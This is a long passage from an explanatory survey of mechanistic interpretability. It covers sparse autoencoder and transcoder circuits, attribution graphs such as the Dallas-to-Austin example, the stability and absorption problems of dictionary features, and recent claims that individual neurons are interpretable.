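where b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues kept ε and made it a node of its own. The latents and the error then add up to exactly the original activation, so rewriting the model in these terms doesn't change its output.

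The dictionaries contain too many latents to patch one by one, so the researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each latent shifts the model's output toward one of the two verb forms. Because the basic estimate was too low for some nodes in the earliest layers, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two prompts, as EAP-IG does. They kept every node whose average effect exceeded a threshold and chose edges in a similar way.

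One group of test sentences, which included "The secretaries near the cars", has the same structure as "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers scored circuits on a scale where 0 is the result of setting every node to its average and 1 is the result of the full model. Circuits of dictionary features scored above 0.5 with about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to reach 0.5.

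The comparison with neurons somewhat favors the latents, because an error node is a whole vector while a neuron is a single number. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits, though removing those of the attention layers and MLPs did less harm. The researchers also excluded the first third of each circuit from the test, because early latents respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

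The smaller circuits chosen for reading by hand have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", some latents detect whether the main noun is singular or plural and directly promote the matching verb form. In a second pathway, latents that detect the clause and its end help carry this information to the last word. Gemma also has latents that stay active from the main noun to the end of its phrase and keep track of the noun's number. Each model handled prepositional phrases like "to the cabinet" with mostly the same latents it used for clauses. This account of agreement is clear and plausible, but each of the small circuits scored only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depends on nodes outside them.

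### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether their labels were good enough to act on. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They found the latents the classifier depended on, read examples of each, and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which were 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma.

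The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Irrelevant latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
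| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

With retraining, the method needed no balanced labels to do as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Neurons didn't work as a substitute. Hardly any relevant neurons were interpretable, and even when the researchers used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to ablate, profession accuracy reached only 75.5% in Pythia and fell to 65.1% in Gemma.

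This is one of the better demonstrations that latents are useful, because labelling the latents wrongly would have produced a bad classifier. But the researchers had planted the shortcut, so they knew what to look for. An unfamiliar shortcut might be harder to recognise from a list of latents.

### A negative result on GPT-2 small

The agreement prompts differ only in number, so anything else the model computes cancels out. Explaining a single prediction on ordinary text is harder. Marks and colleagues produced circuits for thousands of behaviours found by clustering such text, but they called evaluating these circuits an open problem. Some were informative, such as the circuit for a cluster about continuing sequences, which combined a general mechanism for counting upwards with narrower ones that copy patterns such as "A3 … A".

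An independent group reimplemented the algorithm for GPT-2 small and tried to explain the model's predictions on five prompts. For each, they looked at the latent with the largest estimated contribution. After "Copyright (C", it promoted closing parentheses, and after "To be or not to be, that is the", it promoted "question". In the other three cases, it didn't single out the word the model predicted. After a prompt about basketball that ended in "Michael", for example, it promoted the surnames of various Michaels. Even in the two successful cases, the latents that fed into the top one either had no clear meaning or responded to casual exclamations. The group concluded that latents from separate layers can't be combined into a full explanation and that dictionaries probably have to span layers.

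The experiment used only five prompts, and the group didn't try a dictionary that spans layers on them. The method failed on those prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that the lack of such a dictionary was the reason. It does show that a graph can leave a prediction unexplained even when each of its latents has a label.

### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoder latents are hard to connect when an MLP lies between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP and another latent after it. Patching may show that the first activates the second on one prompt, but on another prompt different neurons are active in the MLP, so the same connection can be stronger, weaker or absent.

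A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of describing the activations on either side of it. It has the form of a sparse autoencoder, but its target is the MLP's output. For an input x,

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

TC(x) = W_d z + b_d

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + z3 + …)

Each latent has an encoder vector e, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the output. If latent i is in an earlier layer than latent j, its direct contribution to j at the same token, leaving aside rescaling, is

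z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Only the first factor depends on the prompt, so researchers can study the connections without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one latent's encoder vector by the lookup vectors of all the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a latent for surnames, many of them Polish.

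Transcoders seem no less interpretable than autoencoders. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods in a testbed where the true features are known. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder's.

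### From transcoders to a replacement model

A model often strengthens the same signal in one layer after another. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every repetition shows up as a new latent, and the resulting chains are long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid most of this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer but helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

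a(l) = JumpReLU(W_e(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

Here x(l) is the stream that layer l receives, a(l) contains the activations of the latents that read from it, and ŷ(l) is the reconstructed MLP output. The matrix W(1→l) contains the directions that the latents of layer 1 write at layer l. Training minimises the squared error in ŷ, summed over layers, plus a penalty on latent activity.

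On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this path to latents in layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues substitute these reconstructions for all the MLPs, keep the original attention layers, and call the result a replacement model. With 10 million latents, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts where the original was right but no more than 80% confident, which excluded the easy cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the research model is also relatively small. Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the memory tasks it studies.

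A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a local replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to rebuild, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. The error nodes and frozen values guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

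### Computing an edge weight

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents at each token, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. An edge weight is the source latent's value times the strength of its connection to the target. With attention frozen, every head multiplies by fixed numbers, so the connection is linear.

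Suppose a latent for plural nouns has the value 4 at "keys", and a latent at "cabinet" promotes plural verbs. One head links them. In the original run, it put an attention weight of 0.5 on "keys". The head's matrices turn the first latent's decoder vector into one whose dot product with the second latent's encoder vector is 1.2. If we ignore rescaling,

connection = 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6

edge weight = 4 × 0.6 = 2.4

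Suppose the second latent also receives −0.4 from a latent for the singular noun "cabinet" and 1.0 from an error node. Its total input is then 2.4 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 3.0. If its threshold is 2, it is active with the value 3.0. Halving the first latent would reduce its edge to 1.2 and the total to 1.8, which is below the threshold, so the second latent would switch off.

In a real graph, the connection is a sum over every route through attention heads and the residual stream, and over all the layers the source writes to. The example also shows two gaps in such graphs. A third of the second latent's total input comes from an error that nobody can interpret, and the graph uses the attention weight of 0.5 without explaining how it arises.

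Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and discard the weakest. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group latents with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

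### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) computed the graph with a transcoder of 30 million latents. In one path, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through latents that promote that word. In another, latents for "capital" activate latents that promote the names of capitals, which also raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so it contains both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut.

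Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and labels before intervening on the original model. To inhibit a group, they set its latents to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the group that promotes capitals and left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

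The swap is a more specific test. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the latents for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, though places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

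If the model only had a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. So the swap is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that representation and how much from a memorised link, since a strong intervention on one can override the other.

The intervention method also guarantees some of the apparent confirmation. When Lindsey and colleagues intervene on a latent that writes to many layers, they hold those layers at their altered values up to a chosen point. Before that point, other latents can only respond as the graph's direct edges predict. The researchers therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

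Arithmetic provides another check with a definite right answer. On "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they inhibited the latents for a final 6 in the first number, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit but kept the tens digit. Inhibiting the latents for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 for the last digit would have given 92. The graph separated the paths correctly but didn't predict every result.

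### How many prompts the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had no fixed criterion for "satisfying". They present their published cases as successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In their best-known case, latents for a rhyming word such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended in it. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or the transcoder failed to capture the plan.

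Some failures come from poor reconstruction. When a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

Other problems arise because a graph normally shows only active latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which latents for familiar people suppress. Explaining why the model answers a question wrongly instead of declining therefore requires knowing why the "unable to answer" latents are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues added such latents to the graph by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works, but it requires a hypothesis and matched prompts, and attribution graphs were supposed to reduce the need for both.

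### The missing attention patterns

Frozen attention is a more basic limitation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information about "Sally" reached the last word, but not that a head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph therefore omits a mechanism that earlier circuit analysis of whole heads had already explained in small models.

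A graph with fixed attention also leaves out a step in two examples from earlier sections. In the indirect-object circuit, it omits how the S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Movers attend. For "The keys to the cabinet", it could show that the plural information comes from "keys", but not why the head attended to "keys" rather than the nearer noun.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can make their graphs essentially useless. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. On further investigation, they found three latents that were active on correct answers and affected the outcome. They suggest attributing each attention score to pairs of latents, one at each of the two tokens. This is mathematically possible, but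 the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents.

### The same output by different steps

An explanation may also lack explanatory faithfulness, meaning that its steps don't match the model's. For example, if an MLP outputs its first input, x1, and x1 always equals x2 in the training data, a transcoder that outputs x2 has zero error on that data. But it gives the wrong source for the output and fails as soon as the inputs differ. The mistake shows up in the derivatives, because only the MLP's output changes with x1. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which penalises such differences during training.

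*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the derivatives of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace. In later layers of Gemma 3 4B, most of the agreement came from latents that closely match single neurons. The other latents agreed with the MLP much less.

Cross-layer transcoders carry an extra risk, because one latent that writes directly to ten layers can stand in for ten separate steps. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer graph showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through successive layers. The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but it doesn't show this reinforcement, so it is less accurate if the model really works that way.

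Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was already about 0.4 of the size of the effect. The differences grew with each layer. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. However, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first in the original model. The graphs are therefore fairly good at showing which latents influence each other, but much less reliable for predicting the effects of a change over many layers.

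Circuits in vision models also need to be tested on more than their output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, built circuits from latents that scored up to 94% at reproducing a model's output. Because this score does not measure the connections, they also ablated nodes and measured how far the activity of later nodes in the circuit fell. For the same model, the average drop was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% in random circuits. The connections were better than chance, but by far less than the output score would suggest.

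### Grouping latents by hand and by machine

Researchers also use judgement when they group latents into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. A group labelled "say 'during'" therefore combines latents that are more specific than the label, and a different prompt may need a different group. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found no automated method that could produce all the groupings they needed. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

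This became a bottleneck as more people made graphs. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open library that works with Neuronpedia.

Patel and colleagues automated the grouping with a language model, which writes a description of each latent, sorts the descriptions into groups, and then merges or drops groups. Grouping costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a dense one. They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the Dallas one, and it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable latents that the method missed. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and amplifying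 them made the right answer more likely.

They also compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model read the description of a group and had to pick out the one latent, among ten, that belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. When the task was to pick out texts that activate a group's latents, scores were equal for the two kinds of group. The first test may favour the automatic groups because the automatic method uses only descriptions to form them, while people also consider how latents connect.

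Other methods group features using more than their descriptions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents by how they respond to a set of related prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units by which input words activate them and which outputs they promote. They recovered interpretable groups for the Dallas task from graphs of plain neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found groups that could steer the model's response to a harmful-advice jailbreak.

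The Dallas example is an easy test because the expected answer is already known. On arithmetic, the labels from Patel and colleagues' method were too coarse to recover the known structure. Patel and colleagues also tried the method without a known answer to look for. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, and a language model chose ten for human review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the next word from the model under study was "Fork". Latents for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

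## Whether dictionaries find the model's own units

Training a dictionary produces latents whatever the activations are like. A latent for Arabic script may match a feature of the model, or it may come from one of many convenient ways to divide up the activations. The difference matters most for circuits built from latents, because such a circuit can show the model's steps only if the model computes with those latents.

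If latents are the model's own features, a second training run should find the same ones, and a larger dictionary should add new ones without changing the old. Both predictions are only partly correct.

### Different latents from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

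Dictionaries with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and those with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap increased with training time and decreased with dictionary size.

Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was about 0.10. So each run misses some interpretable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. They also learned that Google DeepMind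 had started every Gemma Scope dictionary from the same seed, which may explain some of the agreement between them.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M and got a consistency score of 0.80. However, this score is the average similarity of paired latents, not the share of latents that pass the threshold of 0.7. If six out of ten latents have a similarity of 0.98 to their partners and the other four have a similarity of 0.53, the average is 0.80 but only 60% pass.

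| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Share of latents matched in both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | About 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average decoder similarity of matched latents | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Average chance that a latent reappears in another run, by decoder | About 75% |

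Even so, Song and colleagues found better agreement than one would expect from the 42% figure. About 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model gave the labels within those pairs an average of 8.28 out of 10 for closeness in meaning. Similarity was much lower for rare latents, averaging 0.514 for the 127 rarest and 0.964 for the 33 most common. But Song and colleagues had chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and their dictionaries were half the size of the ones that gave 42%.

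They also argue on theoretical grounds that disagreement between seeds doesn't prove the latents wrong. Under strict conditions, including exact reconstruction and enough varied data, sparse dictionaries are unique apart from the order and scale of their latents. These conditions fail when a dictionary has more latents than there are features. In a test with 80 invented features and 160 latents, each dictionary scored 0.95 when matched to the true features, but two dictionaries scored only 0.77 when matched to each other. The spare latents had converged to different, equally good approximations.

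Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable latents also tended to describe surface patterns, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents. More training helped, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

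Dictionary design affects stability, but studies disagree about how. Song and colleagues got their most consistent results with TopK designs. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that 81% of latents were stable in an L1 dictionary, compared with 52% in a TopK dictionary of similar sparsity, though the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

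*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that a dictionary can function well even if its features are not reproducible. It is worth training a few more dictionaries to check that a particular latent reappears in them before relying on it.

### Features that fill a plane

Some of the instability may come from features that aren't single directions, such as the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note that this circle appears when a cluster of latents reconstructs the activations for those words. No single latent represents the whole circle, and many different sets of latents could cover it.

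Take the three directions used earlier, 120 degrees apart in a plane:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of these directions with non-negative strengths. The same is true if we rotate all three by 60 degrees:

(1/2, √3/2), (−1, 0), (1/2, −√3/2)

Two training runs could learn these two sets. Either set can describe every day of the week, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.5. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore count no latents as shared, even though both dictionaries found the same plane.

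Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of the instability in real dictionaries arises this way. They tested the idea on synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Latents for the ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run spanned much the same region of activation space as those from another.

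But that region is large. By their measure, its effective dimension was 59–65% of the stream's, or about 450 to 500 out of 768. Two regions that big would overlap a good deal anyway, so the finding is weaker evidence than a shared plane would be. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one way instability can arise, not that it accounts for every unstable latent.

If they are right, the natural unit is sometimes a plane or a larger subspace, and a list of latents is the wrong format for it. For the days of the week, one could instead report the circle and each day's position on it, and this description would not depend on the seed.

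### Absorption

Dictionary learning can produce the same error in every run, so stability across runs doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own units. The best-understood error of this kind is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described in *A is for Absorption*.

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" with a direction s and the word "short" with a direction w, where s and w are perpendicular and have length one. On "short", both features have strength 1, so the activation is s + w. A dictionary with one latent for each feature rebuilds it with two active latents, at an L1 penalty of 2λ. But a dictionary could instead have a latent with the direction

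(s + w)/√2

and give it the value √2 on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, with one active latent and a penalty of about 1.41λ. On "snake", the "starts with S" latent is active as usual. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which that latent is active on S-words except "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features and a dictionary with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate when both were present, and the specific feature's latent included the general feature's direction. The sparsity penalty caused this failure, since the features were linear and the dictionary was the right size.

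Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in real models, using a task in which the model names the first letter of a word. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but is inactive on "short", where a separate latent for "short" is active instead. The second latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe's "starts with S" direction as the first latent's is, but its activation is about five times as high, so it contributes about the same amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" latent made the model much less likely to give the right letter, but ablation had little effect when they first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction.

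In this case, a probe was more accurate than the matching latent at locating something the model uses. None of the dictionaries matched the linear probes at recognising first letters, and absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure is conservative, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has taken its place. It also relies on ablation at the word, so it doesn't work in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has moved the information about the letter away from the word.

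Absorption could also mislead someone reading a circuit. In "The keys to the cabinet", a latent labelled "plural noun" might be inactive because a latent for the word "keys" also encodes the plural. A graph would then show the "keys" latent promoting "are" directly, and a reader might conclude that the model had memorised which verb goes with that word.

### No right size for a dictionary

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which is called splitting. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with separate latents for words that start with "L" and words that start with "l". Such a split is harmless if we know about it, since the two latents together still cover the concept. But splitting might continue without ever reaching a natural set of units.

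Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary is "canonical", meaning that its latents are unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Latents that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that made it worse duplicated information already there and had to replace old latents instead of joining them. The larger dictionaries contained both kinds.

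Part of a small dictionary's error comes from features it lacks altogether, which is unsurprising because a dictionary with 768 latents can't describe everything in GPT-2. Some latents in the larger dictionaries also resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which is stronger evidence against the idea of a canonical dictionary. The larger dictionaries had combined simple latents into complex ones as well as dividing broad latents into narrower ones.

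Leask and colleagues use a network that represents three colours and three shapes to show why a larger dictionary can fail to find the model's own units. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Using one latent per combination is sparser, so training favours it whenever the dictionary is large enough, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

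To find latents that combine simpler features, researchers trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second dictionary also has a sparsity objective, so its parts could be artefacts too. But they resembled the latents of smaller dictionaries trained directly on the model's activations, which makes it less likely that they are artefacts.

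Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible for someone who uses latents as a tool. It also implies that the researcher partly chooses how broad a latent's category is, so an Einstein latent alone is poor evidence that the model treats Einstein as a single unit.

Newer designs reduce some of these problems. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a dictionary trained to work at several levels of sparsity at once had 2.8% unstable latents, compared with 9.8% for an ordinary TopK dictionary. It explained slightly less of the variance, 87.6% compared with 89.2%. They also pooled latents from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and nearly as good at reconstruction. But pooling can't fix absorption if every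 run absorbs the same features.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a large dictionary misses part of each activation. As noted earlier, Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary reduced GPT-4 to about the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

Extra compute improves prediction slowly, so losing 90% of the compute doesn't mean losing most of what the model has learned. Suppose that a model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Then a tenfold cut in compute multiplies the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, an increase of 12%. The 90% figure doesn't measure the share of features that is missing, but it does show that the missing part contains a lot of what separates a very capable model from one trained with far less compute.

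Leask and colleagues' comparison shows that a dictionary's reconstruction error contains features a larger dictionary can find, which makes the error more worrying than random noise would be. No existing dictionary contains all of the model's units, whatever those units are.

### Dictionaries of untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, and trained dictionaries on the randomised models. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each dictionary, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels by fuzzing.

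For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models largely overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's vector, with new noise each time the token appeared, and the scores fell close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar for trained and random models. The gap was wider for smaller models, which fits the earlier result that Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a shuffled one.

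One likely reason is that a random network still gives each token its own recognisable activations. Most words are rare, so a dictionary can learn latents for individual words, and a label such as "the word 'bank'" will score very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly responded to only one or a few.

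The result seriously weakens label scores as evidence of learned features, but it doesn't show that the latents of trained models are meaningless. Stability across seeds is a better test of whether features are learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high label scores.

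### Neurons as the units

One option, given the problems with dictionaries, is to go back to neurons. The model itself computes each neuron's value, so neurons don't depend on a dictionary's seed, size or sparsity penalty. Researchers gave up on neurons mainly because so many seemed polysemantic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that they had given up too early.

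Cammarata starts *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* with the best-known polysemantic neuron, the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The essay was revised on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

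Cammarata also rejects the example that introduced the word "superposition", in which a car detector's signal was spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. If the network had been storing the car signal there for later use, later neurons should recover it from that combination of neurons. Cammarata says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His alternative is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron acquires one meaning during training and then adds related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Superposition would combine unrelated things because they rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalisation combines things because the network learned some connection between them.

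The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that later researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He says 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the small networks should have mixed unrelated things together.

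This is good evidence that an image model of this kind doesn't need uninterpretable neurons. It is less direct evidence about the original InceptionV1, because the repaired model is a different network. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least interpretable neurons, and he reports that they too came to respond to related features. The toy models described earlier still show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse enough, but how much of it occurs in real networks remains an open question.

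### The Qwen3-32B audit

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata and colleagues audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, treating the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range as separate "poles". They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related branches, and about 7% have two related jobs. They don't yet understand 2–4%. They report similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. They promised more detail in a companion paper, which had not appeared when the critics below responded.

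Cammarata contrasts this with a project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. That project used a much stricter test than whether a neuron has one main function. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a neuron passed if a short explanation captured more than half of the variance in its activity, and 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons did.

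A recount of GPT-2 XL's neurons removes the difference between models. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the essay is an important contribution, but he also warns that the figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable.

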